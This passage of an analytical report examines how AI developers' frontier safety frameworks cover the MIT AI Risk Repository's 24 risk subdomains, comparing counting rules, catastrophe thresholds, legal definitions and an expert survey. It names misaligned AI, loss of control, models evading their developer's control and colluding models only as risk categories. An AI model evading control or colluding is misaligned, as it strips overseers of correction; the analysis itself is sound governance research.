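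None of the six has a risk category for **AI welfare** or **multi-agent risks**, and few of the repository's sources discuss them. Microsoft mentions groups of AI agents, but only as a way to get a model's best performance during testing. OpenAI goes further than the six on multi-agent risks by researching models that collude.

### The exceptions: Cohere and NVIDIA

Two smaller frameworks, from Cohere and NVIDIA, cover some of the subjects that the large developers leave out. METR notes that both emphasise risks in particular domains and don't focus solely on catastrophes.

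Cohere divides its risks into malicious use, such as malware and child sexual exploitation, and harmful outputs, such as illegal discrimination and insecure code. In the Domain Taxonomy, malware belongs to 4.2 and discrimination to 1.1. Sexual material involving children fits 1.2 best, though it could go under 4.3 if someone creates it to humiliate or blackmail a victim. Insecure code could go under 2.2 or 7.3.

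NVIDIA's list is closer to the usual one. It includes cyberattacks, unconventional weapons and manipulation, but adds unlawful discrimination "at-scale". In its framework, the risks that apply to a model depend on the model's capabilities, its intended use and how independently it acts. NVIDIA therefore has a reason to treat a model that screens job applicants differently from an equally capable one that writes code.

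Both companies cover only illegal discrimination. This gives them a ready-made threshold, which is hard to find for most social harms, but it leaves out much of subdomain 1.1. For example, a model that always draws doctors as men, a standard case of misrepresentation, is probably legal in most places.

### Who causes the harm, and when?

The table below sorts the same frameworks using the Causal Taxonomy. Coggins and colleagues, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute did not sort them by cause, so this is again an unofficial reading. The table separates each company's main risk categories into deliberate misuse by people, which nearly always happens after release, and everything else.

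| Company | Deliberate misuse by people | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known chemical and biological weapons; new chemical and biological weapons | Misaligned AI; automated research |
| Google DeepMind | Unconventional weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | AI research and misalignment |
| Meta | Cyberattacks and fraud; chemical and biological weapons | Loss of control |
| Microsoft | Unconventional weapons; cyberattacks | Advanced autonomy; loss of control; harmful manipulation |
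| Amazon, from METR's list | Unconventional weapons; cyberattacks | Automated AI research |
| xAI, from METR's list | Malicious use | Loss of control |

Twelve of the frameworks' 21 categories, or 57%, are about people who deliberately misuse a model. Only 18% of the risks in the repository are caused intentionally by humans after deployment. The comparison is rough, because xAI puts several weapons into one category and Anthropic splits one subject into two, but no plausible recount would lower the 57% to 18%.

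Harmful manipulation is in both columns because the entity label can depend on wording, as it can in the repository. Google DeepMind writes about people who misuse a manipulative model, so the entity is human. Microsoft describes a model's ability to distort beliefs and doesn't mention a user, which suggests the entity is AI.

Harm before release (which, in the repository's terms, includes harm during internal use) gets less attention, although recent revisions are changing this. Google DeepMind reviews its safeguards against misuse only before it releases a model to outsiders. For misalignment and automated research, it also requires a review before risky internal use, but not before further training. Meta goes further and says that when continued development could itself contribute substantially to a catastrophe, it will proceed only if the risk is within acceptable levels.

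Company frameworks address unintentional harm least often. Anthropic allows that somebody might "inadvertently" direct an AI system towards sabotage, for instance through a mistake in training. Meta describes a scenario in which development outpaces evaluation, which could also happen without anybody intending harm. Both accidents would probably begin inside an AI company.

None of the 21 categories is mainly about AI systems that harm people by accident after release, although this is the second most common combination of cause, intent and timing in the repository. It is also typical of discrimination, privacy and false information. Besides being less dramatic than a pandemic, the missing subdomains therefore generally involve harm that requires neither a malicious user nor a model with goals of its own.

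### A check against a different list

A 2026 online forum post shows a similar pattern without using the repository. It scored 21 governance documents, including laws, international declarations and company frameworks, on a separate list of 29 risks. A document got 0 for ignoring a risk, 1 for mentioning it, 2 for containing some provisions on it and 3 for also having means of enforcement. The average of all 609 scores was 0.64.

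| Group of risks | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Security and conflict | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Governance and institutions | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Human and societal | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Economic and systemic | 0.3 | 0.0 |

The European Union's AI Act scored only 1.3 on alignment and control and 0.5 on security and conflict, so the two companies' voluntary frameworks did better than the law on the risks the frameworks target. The forum author suggests that companies write most about risks they already have the tools to manage, such as those they can test for. Job losses would require action by labour ministries and schools, and companies are unlikely to write binding rules about their own market power.

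One person assigned the scores, and at least one of the reported results must be wrong or oddly calculated. According to the post, no company document scored 3 on any individual risk. If so, no company could average more than 2 on a group of risks, yet two companies have averages of 2.3. The post also predates the current versions of Anthropic's framework and probably Google DeepMind's. The decimals aren't very reliable, but an error of this size wouldn't explain the gap between 2.3 and 0.3.

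## How much does the score depend on how one counts?

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework covers between 0% and 43% of the repository's list, depending on the counting rule. Every score below is calculated from the table by Coggins and colleagues, with their verdicts unchanged. They gave no percentage and wrote only that the framework does not prioritize evaluating 21 of the 24 kinds of risk. "Planned" here means what they call "requests".

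| Counting rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Subdomains with guaranteed evaluation | 0 of 24 | 0% |
| Planned evaluation, with partial credit for partial coverage | At most 1.55 of 24 | 6% |
| Planned evaluation, with each test credited to one subdomain only | 2 of 24 | 8% |
| Planned evaluation, leaving out subdomains 6.4 and 6.5 | 2 of 22 | 9% |
| Planned evaluation | 3 of 24 | 12.5% |
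| Planned evaluation, plus half a point for planned research | 4.5 of 24 | 19% |
| Planned evaluation or research | 6 of 24 | 25% |
| Domains with any planned evaluation | 3 of 7 | 43% |

### What each rule assumes

The simplest score is 3 of 24 subdomains. A subdomain gets full credit if OpenAI plans to test for any part of it, which is generous, and no credit if OpenAI plans only research, which is strict.

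Counting research as well as testing doubles the score to 25%. This treats studying a risk as equal to testing for it, although only a test can show that a particular model has crossed a threshold. Giving research half a point is a compromise, but nothing in the framework supports that exact weight.

The 43% comes from counting whole domains. OpenAI plans tests in domains 4, 6 and 7, and a domain counts as covered if even one of its subdomains is tested. Coggins and colleagues placed OpenAI's tests for AI self-improvement in 6.5 Governance failure, so OpenAI gets credit for all of domain 6, including job losses and carbon emissions. Counting research as well does not change the score, because the three researched subdomains are in domains that are already covered.

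Someone might leave out 6.4 Competitive dynamics and 6.5 Governance failure because they describe society more than a model. That removes one of OpenAI's three tested subdomains and leaves a score of 2 of 22. But much of the rest of domain 6 describes society too. Whether a few firms end up with most of the wealth (6.1), for example, depends on tax law and competition policy as well as on AI. Anyone who removes categories therefore has to explain why they stopped where they did. Removing all of domain 6 gives a score of 2 of 18, or 11%.

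If each of OpenAI's tests is credited to only one subdomain, following the repository's own coding rule, the self-improvement tests count only under 7.2 (AI possessing dangerous capabilities) and 6.5 gets no credit.

Partial credit can be given for the share of each definition that OpenAI's tests cover. The definition of 4.2 lists seven kinds of weapon: cyber, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, high explosives and autonomous weapons. OpenAI plans tests for three, so it earns 3/7 of a point. The definition of 7.2 lists eight capabilities, and Coggins and colleagues credited OpenAI with testing for one, AI development, which earns 1/8. Even with a full point for 6.5, the total is only 0.43 + 0.125 + 1, or about 1.55. Crediting the weapons and hacking tests to 7.2 as well would raise it to 1.8.

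The scores of 3 of 24 and 6 of 24 are the easiest to defend, because they use the whole list and need no further judgements about the published verdicts. The 43% score is the hardest to defend, because it shows almost nothing a reader would want to know about domain 6.

### Why the list gives such different numbers

The subdomains differ greatly in breadth. Subdomain 4.2 includes everything from malware to nuclear weapons, while domain 1 has separate subdomains for AI that treats groups unfairly (1.1) and AI that works less well for some groups (1.3). If each of the seven kinds of weapon were its own subdomain, the list would have 30 entries. OpenAI's planned tests would cover 5 of them (17%), and its planned tests and research together would cover 10 (33%). Both scores would be about a third higher without any change to OpenAI's framework.

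The domains also differ in size. Misinformation has only two subdomains, while domains 6 and 7 have six each and together account for half the possible points in any score out of 24.

Overlap between subdomains matters most for companies with short lists. A framework that covered only biological weapons would score 1 of 24 if the coder credited its tests only to 4.2, and 2 of 24 if the coder also credited them to 7.2, whose definition includes weapons development. The same choice makes no difference to OpenAI's 3 of 24, because OpenAI already gets credit for 7.2 for another reason.

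The number of subdomains used as the denominator also changes. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a 2024 paper by Gabriel and colleagues, covered 16 of the 23 subdomains in the repository's first version, or 70%, more than any other source. When the list grew to 24, the same 16 became 67%. OpenAI's three subdomains would have been 13% of the older list. These changes are small, but a larger revision could easily make a company appear to improve or decline between two editions of a ranking. The MIT AI Risk Initiative calls its resources "living datasets" and tells AI assistants to check the current pages before giving version numbers or making claims about coverage.

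Every subdomain counts equally toward the score. A company that tested its models only for unfair treatment, toxic content and unequal performance would score 3 of 24, the same as OpenAI does with its tests for pathogens, cyberattacks and self-improving AI. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the repository does not weight risks by likelihood or severity.

### Would two people give the same score?

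Nobody knows how often independent coders would agree, since Slattery and colleagues have not tested the taxonomies with outsiders. The agreement test they ran before the main screening covered only which documents to include. Two team members separately judged the same 23 records and agreed on 21 (91%).

OpenAI's framework gives some idea of how much two readers could disagree. Suppose a strict reader credits only subdomains 4.2, 7.1 and 7.2, and a generous reader credits those and five more. They would agree on 19 of the 24 subdomains, or 79%. But both would leave most subdomains blank, and given how many each one credits, chance alone would produce agreement on 62.5%.

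Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between coders, corrects for this. It divides the agreement above chance by the most that was possible above chance:

(0.792 − 0.625) ÷ (1 − 0.625) = 0.44

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. By a common rule of thumb, 0.44 is moderate agreement. The strict reader's score would be 12.5% and the generous reader's 33%.

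Two people can also reach the same score by counting different subdomains, so a matching percentage doesn't show that they agree. The strict reader counted three subdomains, or 12.5%, and Coggins and colleagues also found planned evaluation in three. But the strict reader's three include misaligned AI (7.1), while theirs include governance failure (6.5) instead.

Some subdomains are probably harder to code than others. The MIT AI Risk Initiative told readers of its *AI Governance Map* to disregard the high ranking of subdomain 6.5, because the language model that did the coding had not interpreted the category accurately enough.

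### Frequent mention doesn't mean greater danger

For each subdomain in the repository, Slattery and colleagues report two numbers that look like weights: the share of the database's entries that belong to it and the share of source documents that mention it. If subdomains were weighted by their share of entries, OpenAI's planned tests would cover about 14% of the list, and its tests and research together about 30%.

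But these numbers measure how much people have written about a risk, not how dangerous it is. Toxic content (1.2) accounts for 8% of the entries, and cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm (4.2) for only 5%, though few people would consider a chatbot that swears more dangerous than one that helps somebody make a pathogen. Toxic content probably has more entries because many lists divide it into hate speech, violence, pornography and so on, and each item becomes an entry. Counting documents reverses the order, with 60% mentioning 4.2 and 33% mentioning toxic content.

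A single long report can also change the figures. False information and multi-agent risks each account for 3% of entries, but 37% of documents mention false information and only five mention multi-agent risks. One of those five, by Hammond and colleagues, is entirely about multi-agent risks.

Counting documents has a different problem, since teams that wrote several are counted more than once. Weidinger and colleagues contributed three lists, from 2021, 2022 and 2023, that build on one another. All three are among the roughly 27 documents that mention environmental harm.

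The shares also change as the team adds sources. In the first version, 12% of documents mentioned competitive dynamics, and now 21% do. Adding older papers on the subject would also raise the share, so the increase doesn't show that competition between AI developers has become more dangerous since 2024, though it may well have.

A risk that few documents mention may still be important. Only 3% of the repository's documents mention AI welfare and 7% mention multi-agent risks, but Slattery and colleagues argue that both deserve more attention as AI systems become more autonomous.

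### What published risk lists cover

A score of 12.5% is less bad than it sounds, because the published risk lists behind the repository cover 8 of the 24 subdomains on average, or about 35%. Individual lists cover between 1 and 20. These figures leave out two of the 74 documents, which contained no risks that the team could code by subdomain.

Only 13 of the remaining 72 documents cover more than half the subdomains. Thirty cover six or fewer, and eight cover three or fewer. So even among documents written to classify AI risks, a count of six subdomains for OpenAI would not be unusual, though a count of three would put it near the bottom.

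Lists about extreme harm are among the shorter ones. *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, the 2023 paper on testing for dangerous capabilities, covers two subdomains, 4.2 and 7.2, and OpenAI plans tests in both. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, covers six. OpenAI also plans tests or research in six, and four are the same. The paper's other two are mass disinformation and surveillance (4.1) and concentrated power (6.1).

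Both OpenAI's score and the baseline depend on whether one counts domains or subdomains. The average document covers 67% of the seven domains, while OpenAI's planned tests cover 43%. OpenAI's coverage is almost two-thirds of the average when counted by domain, but little more than a third when counted by subdomain.

The comparison also counts OpenAI under a stricter rule than the risk lists. A list gets credit for a subdomain if it presents a single risk that belongs there, while OpenAI gets credit only if it plans to test for or study such a risk. Under the looser rule, OpenAI would also get credit for its passages on security (2.2) and on models that collude (7.6), which would bring its total to eight subdomains, the same as the average list.

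The average is still only a point of reference. A risk list is meant to describe a field, and adding another item has no downside. But OpenAI has to do some work for every risk it adds, so there is no particular reason it should reach 8 of 24.

### The 34% that wasn't about companies

When the repository launched in August 2024, Slattery and colleagues reported that its 43 documents covered an average of 34% of the 23 subdomains. They also gave the average as 7 of 23, which is 30%, and this has caused confusion about the baseline. Their breakdown by subdomain implies an average of about 7.7, so the 34% is correct and they seem to have rounded 7.7 down to 7.

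The 34% describes published classifications of risk, most of them academic papers. FM magazine's *Research uncovers ‘critical’ knowledge gaps in AI governance*, an article for management accountants, wrongly reported that companies on average overlook nearly two-thirds of the subdomains, though it later correctly attributed the 34% to the average "AI risk framework". ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* made a milder mistake by describing these classifications as "adoption frameworks" intended to promote safe use of AI, but it did mention that the team would examine companies' documents later.

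In its press release, MIT CSAIL said that the project's next phase would include analysing the public documents of AI developers and large companies. But the release began with organisations rushing to adopt AI, then moved on to gaps in "existing AI risk frameworks", so someone who works in business could reasonably mistake these frameworks for companies' own policies. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy presented the 34% as a sign of how fragmented the literature on risk is.

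The 34% figure does not measure how many of the subdomains OpenAI's competitors cover. Treating it as a company average would make OpenAI, at 12.5%, look far worse than them. The MIT team has since searched company documents, but that work has so far produced only preliminary results.

### How to report a score

A scorer can avoid most of these problems by publishing the verdict on every subdomain with the passage that supports it, as the repository does for its own entries. Coggins and colleagues did this for only four of their six positive verdicts. A negative verdict has no passage to quote, so the scorer should list the sections they checked and the search terms they used.

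The results are more useful as a profile than as a total score. For subdomain 4.2, a profile of OpenAI's framework would list the seven kinds of weapon separately, with planned tests for three, research on two and nothing on the other two. It would leave subdomain 6.6, Environmental harm, blank. Readers who care mainly about weapons or mainly about emissions could check the coverage of those risks without accepting anyone else's weighting.

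A scorer who still wants a single number should state the counting rule and the versions of the company's document and the repository. For example, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (version 2, April 2025), scored against the 24-subdomain version of the repository, covers 3 subdomains if only planned evaluation counts and 6 if planned evaluation or research counts.

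## Is it unfair to hold a framework written for catastrophes to a list of everything?

A developer could accept the count of subdomains and still object to the comparison. Companies write frontier safety frameworks for catastrophes, while the repository includes any AI risk that somebody has classified, so a low score may show only that the two have different purposes. That is a good reason for a company not to test for all 24 kinds of risk, but a much weaker reason to leave most of them out of its framework without explanation.

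### The case for a short list

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) contains the fullest defence of a narrow scope. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the Forum's members at the time, and all six had frameworks. According to the Forum, many developers already have policies for a broad range of risks, and the framework adds a layer of scrutiny for the few that conventional risk management may not be able to handle. Those risks share four features:

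- **Heightened marginal risk.** The model makes something newly possible, for instance by letting unskilled people build chemical weapons that once required a well-resourced state. A model that is only about as useful as a search engine doesn't qualify.
- **Severity and scale.** The result could be severe harm to many people, or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars.
- **Credibility.** There is a believable path from the model to the harm, although the harm may still be unlikely.
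- **Velocity and irreversibility.** The harm could be immediate or impossible to undo, and there is usually too little warning for the developer to react.

The last feature explains why frameworks rely so heavily on tests before release. If a harm develops slowly, a company can notice the first cases and change its product, but once somebody releases an engineered pathogen, it is too late for that. The company has to act before anyone is hurt, and it may have to limit deployment or stop development, which few companies would do over an ordinary product fault.

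The Forum points out that nuclear energy, finance and national security also separate manageable risks from those that need exceptional precautions, which lets an organisation match its resources to the likelihood and impact of each risk. It adds that governments broadly agree about extreme risks, whereas culture may affect how people see other AI harms. Governments disagree about which speech is toxic, for example, but almost any of them would call a nerve gas attack a disaster.

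OpenAI uses a stricter version of the same idea, which it based partly on Meta's framework. It tracks a capability only if the risk meets all five of these criteria:

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Plausible | OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm |
| Measurable | OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm |
| Severe | The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars |
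| Net new | Nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with tools from about 2021 and no frontier AI |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to remedy it |

Another argument for a short list is that a framework matters most when a company might stop work because of it, and a company is unlikely to accept the expense and delay of stopping very often. The Forum and OpenAI only hint at this argument when they write about giving the worst risks enough attention. When OpenAI tightened security around its research in August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach and the first signs that Astra might be Critical, it reported "great cost and delays to frontier research".

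False alarms make the problem worse. Suppose each risk on a list has its own test, and each test has an independent 5% chance of wrongly stopping a harmless model. The chance of at least one false alarm is 14% with three tests (1 − 0.95³) and 71% with 24 (1 − 0.95²⁴). A company that had to stop for most of its models would soon find ways around the tests, and its staff might take an alarm about pathogens no more seriously than any other.

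This is a strong argument against setting 24 conditions for halting development, but not against covering 24 risks in a framework and responding to them in different ways. OpenAI already has a second tier, Research Categories, which it studies without promising to halt development if a model reaches a certain level.

### How large is a catastrophe?

Even if a framework should cover only catastrophes, somebody has to decide how large a harm must be to count as one. The Forum cites the definition in the UK's National Risk Register, a government list of emergencies, as one example. The table compares that definition with three others, including the one in Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), California's law on frontier AI.

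| Definition | Harm to people | Economic damage |
|---|---|---|
| UK National Risk Register | More than 1,000 deaths | Tens of billions of pounds |
| Frontier Model Forum | Severe harm to many people | Tens of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage |

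A cyberattack that killed 200 people and destroyed $5 billion of property could meet California's definition but would fall far short of OpenAI's, which sets a financial threshold at least a hundred times higher. Neither figure is obviously wrong, but the company chooses its own threshold, and that choice helps determine which risks it lists. A reader told that a framework covers only catastrophes therefore still needs to know why the company set the threshold there and which risks fell below it.

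Companies seldom explain fully why their frameworks exclude certain risks. When SaferAI rated these explanations, no company scored above 50%. OpenAI, for example, gives detailed reasons for only researching the risk from nuclear weapons, but doesn't say which of its criteria persuasion fails to meet.

The missing explanations matter more now that people outside the companies rely on frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* suggests that current frameworks are more useful for a company's own learning than for holding it to account. A regulator who reads only the list doesn't know why a company dropped a risk, though the company's staff may.

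A useful explanation could be one sentence long. Discrimination, for example, seems to meet at least two of OpenAI's criteria, since it is easy to trace how a biased model leads to unfair treatment and researchers can measure bias. It probably fails the severity criterion, because OpenAI counts only deaths, grave injuries and financial losses. If OpenAI said so, readers could argue with the reason, perhaps by objecting that its definition of severe harm ignores people's rights.

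### Catastrophes that build up slowly

Coggins and colleagues object to the criteria themselves, arguing that a capability can enable severe harm without being measurable, net new, or instantaneous or irremediable. A company that requires all of these, they argue, will miss some of the catastrophes its framework is supposed to prevent. They cite the philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Adam Bales. Kasirzadeh contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with an accumulative one, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken institutions until society collapses from a shock it could once have absorbed. Bales describes a "polycrisis", in which several AI-related problems arise together and make one another harder to manage.

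The argument is most convincing for the "measurable" criterion. A nuclear weapon could kill thousands of people, and OpenAI expects nuclear risks to be much more severe than radiological ones. Yet it places both in its Research Categories instead of tracking them, partly because the relevant knowledge is classified. Limits on the science and on access to data are sensible reasons not to run a test, but they have no bearing on how bad the outcome would be. The Research Categories soften the problem because they let OpenAI keep a risk on its list before it can measure it. A company with no second tier would have to leave the risk out.

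Coggins and colleagues are less convincing on "instantaneous or irremediable", because the criterion requires only one of the two. A slow harm still qualifies if nobody can reverse it. If AI helped a small group take permanent control of a country over ten years, the outcome would meet this criterion. The criterion excludes slow harms that seem fixable at every stage.

Some harms of that kind could become very large. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users and contributes each year to the death or grave injury of one in 200,000 of them. That is 5,000 people a year, enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, although no single event hurts more than one person. The example is invented, but Coggins and colleagues cite press reports alleging that persuasive AI has already contributed to deaths.

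OpenAI could reasonably call the harm in this example remediable, since it can retrain the model or change the product after the first cases. The Forum concentrates on fast harms for the same reason. But having time to correct a slow harm helps only if somebody is counting the cases and has the authority to act on them. A company that leaves slow harms out of its framework because it can correct them later should therefore say who watches for them and what would prompt a correction.

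"Net new" raises a different problem, even for risks that every framework covers, because a company has to decide what to compare its model with. The Frontier Model Forum says a company can use a fixed baseline, such as the tools that existed in 2023, or whatever is available when it makes its assessment, including rival models. In June 2025, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all compared their models with existing tools. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons used the tools available in 2021 as its baseline.

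The Forum acknowledges that a moving baseline can lead to "risk creep", in which many small increases add up. For example, suppose a framework requires action when a model raises the chance of an attack by 10%, and each new model raises it by 4% compared with the models already on the market. After ten models, the chance has risen by 48% (1.04¹⁰ ≈ 1.48), and no company has had to act. With a fixed baseline, the third model would have crossed the threshold, because 1.04³ is about 1.12.

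A fixed baseline has drawbacks too. The Forum notes that it could hold back a careful company while less careful rivals go ahead, and that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. OpenAI tries to combine the two approaches by measuring capability against a 2021 baseline, while its clause on rivals lets it relax its safeguards if the overall risk wouldn't meaningfully rise. Risk could still accumulate over a series of such adjustments, since each might seem harmless compared with the situation after the previous one.

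A catastrophe can build up through bioweapons and cyberattacks as well as through job losses or damaged trust. A company that covers only subdomains 4.2 and 7.2 would miss this buildup if it compared each new model with the latest ones, and its score out of 24 wouldn't show the mistake.

### Does another policy handle the rest?

The Forum's defence depends on other policies handling the risks that frameworks omit, which anyone can check for a particular company and risk. OpenAI's treatment of discrimination (1.1) and overreliance (5.1) is a useful test because Coggins and colleagues found no commitment on either in the Preparedness Framework, and both risks affect ordinary users.

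The standard of comparison is biological weapons, for which the framework sets out tests, thresholds and safeguards. OpenAI repeats the tests from model to model. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released in November, still has sections on all three Tracked Categories, with separate biological tests for the High and Critical levels.

**Discrimination.** The OpenAI framework mentions bias once, in a passage on persuasion, where the company says it is still studying how to prevent bias in its products and links to a study of chatbot fairness. OpenAI also tested o3 and o4-mini for fairness and bias in 2025. But the first nine section headings in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) don't mention either subject. They include jailbreaks, health, hallucinations, alignment and the ease of monitoring the model's reasoning.

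OpenAI may have tested Astra for bias under a broader heading, such as its evaluations with challenging prompts, or published the results elsewhere. But the framework doesn't require a bias test, so outsiders might not notice if OpenAI dropped one.

OpenAI has published more on overreliance. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced a test for emotional reliance, in which language models grade whether the chatbot's answers break OpenAI's policy on unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment to ChatGPT. The addendum compared the default model from August 2025 with an updated one from October. The system card for GPT-6 Astra includes mental health tests in which simulated users pressure the model.

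These tests cover only part of the subdomain. They may show whether a chatbot encourages a lonely person to depend on it, but not whether a nurse would trust a wrong dose because the answer sounded confident, which is also overreliance. A test score also doesn't by itself commit the company to anything. OpenAI decided beforehand which level of biological weapons capability would require safeguards. An outsider would need to know the equivalent threshold for emotional reliance, meaning how low the score could fall before OpenAI held back a model.

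OpenAI also relies on a model specification, which describes how its models should behave, and a usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with them. To deal with persuasion, it combines such rules with investigations of misuse. It belongs to the steering committee of a group that sets standards for labelling the origin of digital content, and has supported state bills on the subject in Florida and California.

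For persuasion, rules and investigations may well work better than a capability threshold. A model that writes a moving speech for a charity could write one for a fraudster, so testing persuasiveness alone reveals little about harm. Rules and investigations deal with what people do with the model. Their weakness is that it takes a test or an audit to show whether people follow the rules.

The claim that other policies handle the rest is therefore partly true. OpenAI works on both omitted risks and has published tests for each. But system cards describe what a company did for one model, while a framework sets out in advance what it will do for the next. OpenAI would narrow this gap if it promised to keep testing for bias and set a level of bias at which someone senior must review the release. This would not add any conditions for halting development.

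### What the law counts as in scope

Lawmakers have also had to decide which risks belong in a framework, and California's SB 53 supports the companies' focus on catastrophes. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, through a single incident, to the harm shown in the table above. The incident must involve one of the following: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or the model evading the control of its developer or user.

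Nearly all of this falls under the repository's subdomains 4.2, 7.1 and 7.2. The definition excludes political manipulation, as well as discrimination, emissions and job losses, however large they become. Its "single incident" condition also excludes accumulating harm, so the hypothetical chatbot that hurts 5,000 people a year, one at a time, would not create a catastrophic risk.

The European Union's approach is broader. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and has a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Fundamental rights include privacy and freedom from discrimination, so risks in domains 1 and 2 of the repository could qualify. The code of practice is more specific. It lists four risks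 that developers must consider and requires them to search for others.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has to satisfy both the Californian and European rules. It uses California's figures as an example of severe harm but also includes harmful manipulation, which is only on the European list. An election campaign full of AI-generated lies would rarely kill 50 people in a single incident, but OpenAI presents the figures as only part of its definition, so the definition can still cover such a risk.

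Neither law requires a company to cover the repository's 24 subdomains. A company accused of ignoring environmental harm can fairly reply that California's legislature left it out too. But a law sets a minimum, and complying with it doesn't show that the company had good reasons for omitting everything else. The European code, which combines a short compulsory list with a duty to look for further risks, is the better model for a voluntary framework. The repository would be a sensible place to start looking.

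Legal enforcement also gives companies a new reason to keep their lists short. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a company can be fined up to $1 million under SB 53 for each violation of its own framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Every extra promise is therefore a potential liability. Explaining why it won't test for something exposes a company to less of this risk, because it hasn't promised to run the test.

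### A fairer way to score two frameworks

Two hypothetical companies have frameworks that cover the same 5 of the 24 subdomains. Company A also explains why it excludes nine others, names other policies that deal with eight more, and overlooks two. Company B doesn't mention the remaining 19. Counting only the subdomains each framework covers gives both companies 21%.

A fairer method is to sort every subdomain into one of four groups:

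| Group | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Covered | 5: 2.2, 4.1, 4.2, 7.1, 7.2 | 5: 2.2, 4.1, 4.2, 7.1, 7.2 |
| Excluded with reasons | 9: 3.2, 6.1 to 6.6, 7.5, 7.6 | 0 |
| Handled in another document | 8: 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 2.1, 3.1, 4.3, 5.1, 7.3 | 0 |
| Unmentioned | 2: 5.2, 7.4 | 19: all the others |
| Coverage | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Accounted for | 22 of 24 (92%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |

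The method needs strict rules, or a company could score 100% with one vague sentence. An exclusion should count only if the company names the risk, says which criterion it fails and explains why. "Environmental harm is out of scope" wouldn't be enough. It would be enough to say "A capability test can't measure emissions, which depend mainly on how much computing power we use and where it comes from," even if a reader thought the company should report its emissions anyway.

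A reference to another document should count only if the document exists and contains a test, a threshold or a duty that applies to the risk. Suppose a scorer opens the eight documents Company A refers to and finds that three contain only a statement of values. The three subdomains that relied on them move to "unmentioned", and the company has accounted for 19 of 24, or 79%. This check takes time, but without it the scorer can't tell whether another policy handles the risk.

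The two percentages measure different things, so they shouldn't be added together. A company that covered eight subdomains and ignored the other sixteen would score 33% on both, which is higher than Company A's score for coverage but much lower than its score for risks accounted for. The table can help a reader decide what to examine, but which company is safer depends on which risks they cover, how well they handle them and whether Company A's reasons for not covering the others are good.

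OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is an example of how the method works, although this sorting is unofficial. Coggins and colleagues found planned evaluation or research in six subdomains. OpenAI also points to work outside the framework on three more: persuasion (4.1), bias (1.1) and emotional well-being, which is part of 5.1. Persuasion could go in either of the middle groups, since OpenAI both excludes it and says how it handles it. "Handled in another document" seems better because readers can check it. The other 15 subdomains are unmentioned, so OpenAI has accounted for 9 of 24, or 37.5%.

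A stricter scorer would exclude bias and emotional well-being, because OpenAI mentions them only in passing and links to studies instead of rules. That would leave 7 of 24 subdomains, or 29%. Neither scorer would count OpenAI's general statement that its "safety stack" addresses many less severe harms, because it doesn't say which harms or where. OpenAI could probably account for the remaining subdomains in two or three pages, and it has already done the work for some of them.

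### What survives of the objection

It is unfair to treat 5 of 24 as a failing grade, or to expect a company to stop a release over any one of the 24 subdomains. The four features the Forum describes are good reasons to use the most drastic safeguards on a few risks, particularly where a company must act before anyone is harmed. A framework that tested for everything might also be worse at preventing a pandemic, if false alarms led its owners to ignore it.

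Despite this objection, the company should explain why it left out the other risks. Writing nineteen short explanations wouldn't take testers away from biological weapons or trigger false alarms. The company would also have to check each risk against its own criteria, and it might find that one or two risks it had assumed were mild, or under somebody else's control, belong on the short list.

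## Could the omitted risks be catastrophic too?

The case for a short framework assumes that the omitted risks are less likely to end in catastrophe than the ones it covers. In June 2026, Saeri and colleagues on the repository's team published a survey that tests this assumption. They asked 272 experts how much harm each of the 24 kinds of risk might cause by 2030. The experts gave the highest chances of catastrophe to risks that frameworks usually cover, but they also saw a substantial chance of catastrophe from several that frameworks rarely mention, including power centralization (6.1), inequality and unemployment (6.2) and environmental harm (6.6). However, some outcomes that counted as catastrophic in the survey would not count under OpenAI's framework.

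### How the experts made their estimates

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions anonymously in several rounds. They read one another's ratings and reasons and can then change their own. This helps clear up misunderstandings and reduces the influence of well-known people. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts finished all of them.

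Participants came from 37 countries and needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. Of those who gave an employer, about 45% worked at universities and 4% at frontier AI companies. Participants estimated severity only for risks they knew about, so the number qualified to rate each risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency (7.4). The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design but, according to the team, did not influence the analysis.

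For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The levels covered ten areas of harm, three of which appear below.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
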